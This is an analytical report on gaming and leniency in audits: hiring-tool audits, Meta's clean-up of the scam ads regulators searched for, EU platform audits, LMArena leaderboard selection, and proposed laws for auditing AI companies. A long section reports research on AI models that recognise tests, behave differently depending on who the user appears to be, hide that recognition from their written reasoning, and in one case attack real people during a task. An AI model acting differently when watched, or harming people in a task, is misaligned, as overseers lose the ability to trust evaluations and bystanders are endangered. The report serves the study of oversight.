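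According to the Comptroller's announcement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular difficulty when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Job applicants in these cases often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations. More inspections would help catch employers who ignore the law, but would be less effective against employers who claim to be exempt, unless inspectors can also examine how recruiters use the scores. Lawmakers in other US states must also decide how broadly such laws should apply.

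### Meta and the searches that Japanese regulators made

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public archive of its advertisements called the Ad Library, which anyone can search by keyword. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents about how Meta had handled pressure over fraudulent advertisements. Japan had seen a surge of fake investment offers that used AI-generated celebrity endorsements, and its regulators were searching the archive to see how well Meta was dealing with them.

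According to the Reuters article in Carrier Management (2025), one document called these searches a "simple test" of Meta's effectiveness against scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements. They then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted any advertisement that looked fraudulent, both from the archive and the platforms. The documents described the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams.

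This did remove real scams, as Reuters acknowledged, so it is not a pure case of audit gaming. The trouble is that the company cleaned up most thoroughly where regulators were looking. Suppose there are 10,000 fraudulent advertisements and the regulators' searches would find 500 of them. If staff delete 450 of those, the searches show a 90% improvement, and the platform as a whole has improved by 4.5%. (Reuters did not publish figures that would allow the real calculation.)

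Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that the company had tried to mislead anyone. Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters* quotes Stone as saying that teams regularly check the archive because fewer scams there mean fewer on the platform. That is true if the searches are a fair sample of all the advertisements, but not if Meta chose them to match the regulators' searches. Meta also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50%, which is better evidence of progress because deleting search results would not by itself halve complaints. The figure is still Meta's own, and it reflects everything the company did about scams, not just its checks of the archive.

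Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the tactic "regulatory theatre". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Japan had been considering a rule requiring platforms to verify their advertisers, but did not impose it after the clean-up. According to the documents, Meta then wrote the method into a "global playbook" for use elsewhere. Japan's decision may have had other causes, but Meta evidently thought the tactic was worthwhile.

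The documents show that Meta staff knew about the test and aimed their work at it, which is unusually strong evidence of intent. Their method was crude. Meta could see popular searches because it ran the archive, whereas KPMG needed leaks from inside the audit inspectorate to learn which files the inspectors would open. Regulators could have made the trick harder by drawing a random sample of all advertisements, or by using an oblivious audit, which hides from the operator which entries the auditor has read. Reuters did not report any such response, so the record does not show a second round of testing and evasion.

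### Missing users and a temporary algorithm

In two other disputes about Facebook, researchers also received a misleading picture of the platform, but the evidence that this was intentional is much weaker.

In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, an organisation led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily, then at Stanford. The main dataset, released in 2020, recorded how people viewed and shared web links. In September 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not infer. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had published on widely viewed posts. Facebook apologised to the researchers and blamed a technical error.

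That explanation is plausible. A company trying to look good would probably not have dropped its least political users, since leaving them out makes Facebook look more political than it was. Facebook also published the report that revealed the error. The error still harmed research, because academics had spent well over a year working on faulty data. Giglietto found it by comparing two sources, the same check that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend against deliberate manipulation. This check can show that two sources disagree, but not whether anyone intended the mismatch.

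The second dispute concerns an experiment during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), academics working with Meta, replaced Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some consenting users from late September to late December. They reported in *Science* that these users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the algorithmic feed. Many readers took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm reduced exposure to misinformation.

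Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in the same journal that the experiment ran while Facebook had emergency measures in place to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. They estimated that these measures cut the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by at least 24%. The measures affected the comparison group, which used the algorithmic feed, so the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less from untrustworthy sources than usual. Facebook later withdrew the measures.

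Facebook's emergency measures had the same effect as a defeat device, because the system behaved better during the test than afterwards. But they were a product change rather than an attempt to mislead researchers. Facebook applied them to ordinary users as well as people in the experiment, had spoken publicly about emergency steps, and had an obvious reason for them unrelated to research. The mistake was to treat three unusual months as typical. A dated log of changes to the algorithm, published with the results, would have let readers see the problem.

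### The yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a separate opinion on compliance with each legal duty, either "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend improvements where the opinion is not positive. The company must then publish the report and explain what it will do about the recommendations.

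There are rules to protect the auditor's independence. Auditors must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform nevertheless picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. Three of the four largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

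Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports negative conclusions in every first-year audit except Wikipedia's. In the second year, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. These results are weak evidence that the auditors are strict, because one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, and there are dozens of duties. If an auditor judged 75 of them and each had an independent 1% chance of failing, a platform would have a 53% chance of a negative overall opinion (1 − 0.99⁷⁵).

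The opinions on individual duties are more informative. KPMG conducts some of these audits, and its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, but the percentages exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, so an auditor who stops judging a difficult duty makes the totals look better.

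Wikipedia's results are also a reason to be cautious when comparing years. Wikipedia received no negative opinions in the first year and the highest share of any platform in the second, although it kept the same auditor. It seems unlikely that Wikipedia got so much worse in a year, so the auditor probably changed its approach.

Auditors were stricter where the law gave them something definite to check. In the second year, they reached a negative conclusion in 43% of audit reports on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported and how they can appeal. On the much vaguer duty to reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, they reached a negative conclusion in only 9% of reports and no conclusion in another 17%.

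### What the auditors tested

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first-year audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors had mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These methods can show that a control exists, but are less able to show how a recommendation algorithm treats millions of people over a year.

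The law bars platforms from showing profiling-based advertisements to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Meta's auditor took this to mean the age users had entered themselves. YouTube's auditor wrote that the platform distinguished adults from minors reasonably accurately, but gave no error rate and did not explain how it had checked. Meta and YouTube both passed. TikTok's auditor admitted that it could not establish whether users' choices had changed their recommendations as they should throughout the period, and gave a negative conclusion.

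Solarova and colleagues observe that auditors who acknowledged the limits of their evidence tended to reach negative conclusions, while unsupported claims tended to accompany positive ones. A platform could infer that a less careful auditor is more likely to give it a favourable report. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may contain better tests. They also mention a study of TikTok that shows why auditors should not rely on a platform's description of its own system. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar ones, but those accounts had never commented on anything.

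Platforms also supply many of the standards they are audited against, and a platform that defines "reasonable certainty" for itself has little need to deceive its auditor. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) lists interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks among the responsibilities of X, formerly Twitter.

### Two auditors for X

Unlike the other firms, X's first auditor, the consultancy FTI, gave conclusions on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to give no conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert found that FTI was the only first-year auditor to reach negative conclusions about how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks. X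 refused to carry out the recommendations on those duties, citing the investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit.

BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating. Its overall opinion was negative only because those ten conclusions were missing, as it reached no negative conclusion on anything else. In 2024, FTI had found X's controls for protecting minors insufficient. A year later, BDO's opinion on X's compliance with the same duty was either positive or positive with comments.

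This looks like auditor shopping, and Albert asks whether the audit regime has already been captured. No document shows why X switched, though. It may have had other reasons, such as price, and it may have improved its protection of minors between the audits. Only one other platform of the original 19, AliExpress, changed its auditor, so most companies seem to have been content with theirs.

BDO's reason for holding back is also open to question. An auditor cannot know what the Commission has in its files, but three of the ten gaps concerned X's archive of advertisements, which the law requires to be public. BDO could have searched the archive and reported what happened.

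In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. Two were a paid "blue checkmark" that deceived users and an advertising archive that was neither transparent nor reliably accessible (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The third concerned researchers' access to public data.

In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI judged that X complied with the duty to provide the archive, but remarked that the way of searching it might be impractical. The Commission had already told X in July 2024, the month before FTI finished, that it provisionally considered the archive in breach. FTI and the Commission had seen much the same problem but disagreed about whether it broke the law. X evidently used FTI's favourable finding in its defence, since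 the contents list of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) includes X's argument about the audit's conclusions, but the Commission still found a breach.

### Auditors' opinions beside the Commission's findings

In the other large test, the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had not properly assessed the risk that sellers would offer illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods, or done enough to reduce it. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) adds that the company had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review products. Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* that AliExpress called the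 fine disproportionate and said it had invested substantially in safety. KPMG, AliExpress's first auditor, had declined, because of the investigation, to give an opinion on the company's duties to assess and reduce these risks.

| Platform and duty | Auditor's opinion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| X, advertising archive | FTI: compliant, search could be better. BDO: no conclusion | Breach, December 2025 |
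| X, deceptive design | FTI: controls insufficient. BDO: no conclusion | Breach, December 2025 |
| X, systemic risks | FTI: partly negative. BDO: no conclusion | Still under investigation in December 2025 |
| AliExpress, systemic risks | KPMG: no opinion | Breach, July 2026 |

FTI and the Commission both found that X fell short on design, but for different reasons. In its summary, FTI criticised X for lacking a process to find manipulative features, and did not say that the checkmark was one.

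Four rows are too few to give an error rate for auditors, and they are not a representative sample, because the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects. More decisions may follow, since the European Commission (2026) announced in November that it had provisionally found TikTok in breach of the Act as well. Temu, the other marketplace fined in 2026, cannot be compared in this way because it had published no audit by the end of 2025. In the cases so far, an auditor's refusal to judge has been a poor substitute for an independent opinion, and the audits added least where the Commission had the strongest suspicions.

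Auditors do not always give paying clients the result they want. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that age checks across the site would push people towards less safe alternatives. Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks. FTI's honesty was not enough to change that, because its report had no automatic consequences.

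The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most platforms now compare their practices with them. This also leaves a platform and its auditor less room to agree on a lenient standard.

### Scope, leniency and gaming compared

| What happened | Cases | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming of the measurement | Meta's removal of the advertisements regulators would find | Internal documents describe the aim, and Meta denies trying to mislead |
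| Avoidance through scope | Employers who post no audit in New York | Unknown for any particular employer |
| Lenient reporting | Weak tests of platforms, standards set by the client, no conclusion during an investigation | The incentive is clear, but the motive is not documented |
| Error or product change | Social Science One, the 2020 election study | None |

Avoidance through scope is probably the most common problem. The New York students found no audit at 373 of 391 employers. If one in ten of those 373 used a tool that the law ought to cover, that would be about 37 employers, more than the number of services whose audits KPMG compared. The one in ten is a guess, and an employer without an audit is not the same as a platform with a lenient one. Leniency comes second, but the evidence for it is firmer because anyone can read the reports and see how little some of the auditors tested.

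Deliberate gaming appears once, and it is the hardest of the three to discover. Reuters needed internal documents to show it, and there are surely other cases that nobody has leaked. But there is good reason for gaming to be rarer in audits like these. A New York employer who can declare a tool out of scope does not need software that recognises test applications, and a platform that writes its own benchmarks can pass without hiding anything. In Japan, by contrast, the regulators did the searching themselves, and Meta could not choose them or tell them what to count.

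## AI models that behave differently when tested

In Japan, Meta's staff had to work out what the regulators were searching for, but some AI models can detect a test without any help from the company that built them. So when an auditor gets better answers than ordinary users do, either the company chose to submit a specially prepared version of its model, or a single model responded differently because of cues in the test, which requires no decision by the company.

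A deposited copy of the model can help an auditor tell whether the company is running two versions or the model itself is reacting to the test. If the copy and the public version answer the same questions differently, the company is running two versions. If one copy changes its answers when the auditor adds or removes signs of a test, the model is reacting to those signs. The company may still be at fault, because it could have deliberately trained the model to react this way, much as Volkswagen programmed its engines to recognise an emissions test.

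### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

LMArena runs a public leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena, for language models. A visitor asks a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes produce scores like chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Although the leaderboard isn't an audit, companies advertise their positions on it, so they have a similar reason to game it.

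In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. It published more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and denied training its models on test questions.

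This fits the definition of audit gaming because it improved the test result without improving the product. But Meta's announcement had described the entry as experimental, so the company had disclosed the substitution, though not prominently.

### Keeping the best of many scores

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a subtler way to gain an advantage on LMArena, which let companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers analysed about 2 million contests involving 243 models. They counted 27 private versions tested by Meta and 10 by Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43.

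A company can gain from this even if all its versions are identical. Each score contains some error because the number of votes is limited, and the highest of several scores is probably a lucky one. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, then

expected gain = c × standard error of one score

where c is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, a company that enters 27 identical copies and keeps the best score gains about 20 points without improving anything.

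The researchers tried this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097.

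The size of the advantage is disputed. The paper's simulated figures conflict, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in its summary of findings but about 50 points from 20 in its main text. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation themselves. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The formula gives the same 11 points if the standard error is about 5, which is plausible for 3,000 votes, so LMArena's figure is credible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone.

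Companies can gain more if their versions really differ, because they can pick the one voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, but that is true only if the company releases that version and voters' tastes are a good guide to quality. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more LMArena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited improvement on other tasks. LMArena replies that this test uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

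Singh and colleagues also disagree with LMArena about who could use private testing. They call it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena says that it published the policy in March 2024 and that anyone may submit as many versions as LMArena has room for. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges, and LMArena was defending its own product.

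LMArena (2025) revised its rules that May. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score is "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard.

The leaderboard's operator did not adopt the two proposals that would have limited selection most directly: publishing every private score permanently and capping the number of versions a company can test, for example at three. A company that tests exactly ten versions avoids the provisional label and, if each score has a standard error of 5 points, can still expect luck to raise its best score by about 8 points. New votes will gradually remove this advantage, but they won't correct for a model tuned to please voters. So far, companies have exploited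 the rules and the operator has responded only once, which is too little to call an arms race.

### How a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* describes an experiment in which researchers ran a model through a scenario and then asked whether the scenario had been an evaluation. The model could recognise a test from a tool for submitting answers, a harmful request, an oddly formal user or words such as "testbed".

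Larger models appear to be better at recognizing when they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They used simple classifiers to measure how well each model's internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary use, and found that this improved with size along a regular curve. A company may therefore make a model more test-aware unintentionally by making it bigger. But the classifiers show only that a model contains information about whether it is being tested, and that information may not affect its answers.

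### The same task from different people

To find out whether recognition affects answers, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change the clue. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce did this in a study released in August 2026, although the clue was who was asking and not whether it was a test. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the email address of the user's account. There were four groups of 70:

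- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from other fields
- ordinary Americans, as the baseline

Claude had four tasks, none of which depended on who was asking. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving very hard questions, graded other answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Each task had 100 items per identity.

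When the user was one of the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average differences are too large to be chance but would rarely change the result of an audit. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the effect seems to come partly from the employer's name and partly from the person's fame.

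Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. That drop is nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users, far too large to be explained by picking the most extreme of 280 people. Claude also treated Askell's borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than average and gave her more substantive help. It treated the linguist Emily Bender's requests as suspicious 14 points more often than average and gave her less help.

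Unlike a defeat device, these shifts did not always make the product look better. If Askell had been testing how readily Claude helps with dubious requests, Claude would have looked more permissive than it is with the public. In the self-assessment tasks Claude looked more modest, but the study did not establish whether modesty made its self-assessments more accurate.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 models, and the difference was significant in 16. When they repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again made up eight of the top ten, but Askell ranked only 45th. An auditor therefore can't use one list of names to avoid for all models.

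Older models often mentioned the user's identity in the reasoning they wrote before answering. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. For the Claude Sonnet models in the main experiment, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such mentions. Even so, an auditor who finds no mention of a test in the reasoning can't conclude that the model didn't notice one.

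### How often Claude suspects a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports on its tests of advanced models. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the same figure.

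Considering the possibility is not the same as being convinced, and the figure matters only in combination with two others: how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use, and how much the suspicion changes what it does. If it is suspicious in a share s of cases, then

misconduct rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate when not suspicious

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the auditor measures a misbehavior rate of 1.4%. If it is suspicious in only 20% of ordinary conversations, it misbehaves in 8.2% of them, six times the measured rate. But if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use, or if suspicion doesn't change its behavior, the audit is accurate. The auditor could look at the 4% of test runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test, but 1,000 runs would provide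 only 40 of these, and they may be unusual in other ways.

According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic says the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's earlier *Risk Report*, from August 2026, listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

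Anthropic has also tried to measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested when the model does not write that suspicion down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the method. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores how strongly awareness of a test is connected to a particular choice. The score was high in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This omission is serious because nobody can correct the audit's results for test awareness without that estimate.

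A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

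Newer models behaved better in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Either could explain a lower attack rate.

### Checking models when they don't expect it

The obvious remedy is to examine how models behave in ordinary use, and Krywko's *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* includes two views on this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study of user identity, is not convinced by sampling random interactions,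 because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

Chiodo is concerned with whether a measured rate is accurate. An auditor who samples past conversations at random from the operator's records adds no clue that the model is being tested. This is like measuring a car's exhaust on the road. The sample would show whether the 1.4% in the example was really 8.2%.

Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare or new dangers. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a case, and the auditor would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. A test can create the dangerous situation as often as the auditor likes, and it can be run before the model is released, when there are no ordinary conversations to sample.

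These arguments are compatible because the methods serve different purposes. Tests can search for problems, and samples of ordinary use can show whether the common ones occur as often as the tests suggested. A company could also release a model to a small group first and sample their conversations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly recommends relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live data.

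A dishonest operator could remove the worst conversations from its records before the auditor draws a sample, so the auditor would need a second source, such as users who agree to share their conversations. Users' privacy also limits what an auditor may read.

### Escalation when nobody intends to cheat

If larger models are better at recognising tests, this ability can develop without the operator wanting it or spending anything on it. The auditor would still have to spend more, because each generation of models may detect clues that the last one missed. An honest operator and an honest auditor could therefore end up in much the same escalation as a cheat and an inspector.

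Fines for cheating would not stop models from behaving differently when tested, because nobody has decided to cheat. Fines could still have some effect if operators were liable for any large difference between tested and ordinary behaviour, whatever the cause, since they would then have a reason to measure the difference and train the model to remove it. Without such a rule, a company whose model does well in tests has little reason to ask why, like the employers whose lawyers prefer not to know what an audit might find.

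An honest operator, however, can help the auditor in ways Volkswagen would not have, by supplying records of real conversations from which to build realistic tests and by letting the auditor read the model's internal activity. Anthropic acknowledges on its research blog that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, and it chose its main examples there from runs in which the model did not mention being tested. That precaution is weaker than it used to be, because the newest models rarely mention it when they recognise a test.

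There are some signs of escalation. Anthropic's measure of test awareness rose to 43% in its latest model, and most newer models no longer mention the user's identity, although they still react to it. Evaluators could once read a model's suspicions in what it wrote, but now they need tools that examine its internal workings. The next step in an arms race would be for those internal signs to become unreadable too, but neither the Transluce study nor Anthropic's scores show that happening.

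Developers could bring that step closer by accident. If a company trains a model not to mention during tests that it suspects it is being tested, the model may stop mentioning it but still recognize the tests. The company's reports would then look better, its staff would believe they had fixed the problem, and the next auditor would have less evidence that the model can recognize a test.

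## Laws, agreements and proposals on who audits AI companies

An AI company can refuse to give an auditor nearly everything needed to find out whether its model behaves differently when tested, including records of real conversations and access to the model's internal activity. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require the developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit. In September, California adopted two laws about auditors, and six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump, while Virginia has ordered a study.

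The state audit rules do not apply until 2028 or later, so nobody knows yet how auditors will behave under them. But the wording of the rules already shows which weaknesses lawmakers have addressed. "Blank" in the table means the law or agreement does not settle the question.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
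| Must companies have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No | Voluntary pledge | Blank |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Blank | Blank | The company | Blank |
| Who pays? | The developer may | Blank, though "reasonable compensation" is allowed | The assessed company may | The company, by implication | Blank |
| What access does the auditor get? | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Blank, but the auditor must report gaps in access | Blank | Blank | Blank |
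| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | Details of the auditor, not the audit report | Criteria for approving auditors, not audit reports | Blank | Blank |
| Who checks the auditor? | Blank | A state agency, after a complaint | A state agency, which can withdraw its approval | Blank | Blank |
| What is the auditor's penalty for a false report? | Blank | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of approval | Blank | Blank |

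### Illinois and its yearly audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

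Each company must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that its model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor checks whether the company has written, published and followed the framework.

The company sets its own thresholds for danger. If one developer promises to withhold any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to have senior staff discuss such a model, both can get a clean audit report by keeping their promises. Platforms audited under the EU's Digital Services Act likewise set many of their own standards. Publishing the frameworks helps a little, because readers can compare them and ask why one is weaker.

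The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but BABL AI noted in 2025 that algorithm auditors did not. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. The first few auditors will therefore strongly influence what counts as accepted practice.

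The developer picks the auditor, but the Act has three main safeguards for the auditor's independence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the report must name everyone involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. It is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest. If it doesn't, an auditor could earn more from advising a developer than from auditing it, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

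A ban on fees that depend on the result also does little to stop an auditor from going easy on a developer in order to be rehired the next year. The developer has to retain an auditor annually, and can switch at any time without giving a reason. Few companies are large enough for the Act to cover, so an auditor that specialises in this work will have few clients. If it had three clients paying equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a third. A big accounting firm could afford the loss more easily, but it may want to please the developer in order to sell it other services.

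The Act's best provision gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not limit the auditor to a test account. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for material that would help someone steal or misuse a model, but they make the audit harder to repeat, because a second auditor may find few notes to check. The Act does not list refusing access as a separate violation, although the Attorney General could argue that an audit without access does not meet the Act's requirements.

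No public body has a duty to check the auditor's work. The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days and sends the same redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If either asks for the report, the developer may still redact it, so the officials who enforce the law may know no more about the audit than the public does.

The Act penalizes developers but not auditors, though an auditor who signs a false report could still be liable under other laws, such as those on fraud. A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Even if detection were certain, a single $1 million penalty would not deter a company that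 expected to earn $10 million by releasing a model early. Penalties for several violations could total more, and bad publicity might cost the company more than any penalty.

Incident reports will give the state one other source of evidence. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and members of the public can report them too. If a company's safeguards fail soon after an auditor has praised them, officials could ask what the auditor tested. But most of the incidents that the Act covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it would be bad if officials had many cases to compare.

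### California's register and Virginia's study

Unlike Illinois, which regulates the companies but not their auditors, California has passed a law that regulates auditors. Anyone who audits the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must be on a public register from 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law does not require any company to be audited.

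Registered auditors may not review their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Nobody working on an audit may seek a job with the client until their part in it is over. Earlier versions of the bill also prohibited auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that ban. An auditor who hopes to work for the client afterwards has a reason to be lenient, even if the two never discuss a job in advance.

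AB 1405 does more than the Illinois Act to make auditors disclose the limits of their audits. The report must describe any matters the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. If the auditor could query a model only through an account the developer controlled, the report should say so. But under the law the report goes to the client, not to the public or the state.

This secrecy weakens enforcement, because the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate an auditor only after somebody complains. A client who bought a lenient report is unlikely to complain. But the law protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct, and they are probably the best hope of exposing a dishonest firm. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law had a similar weakness.

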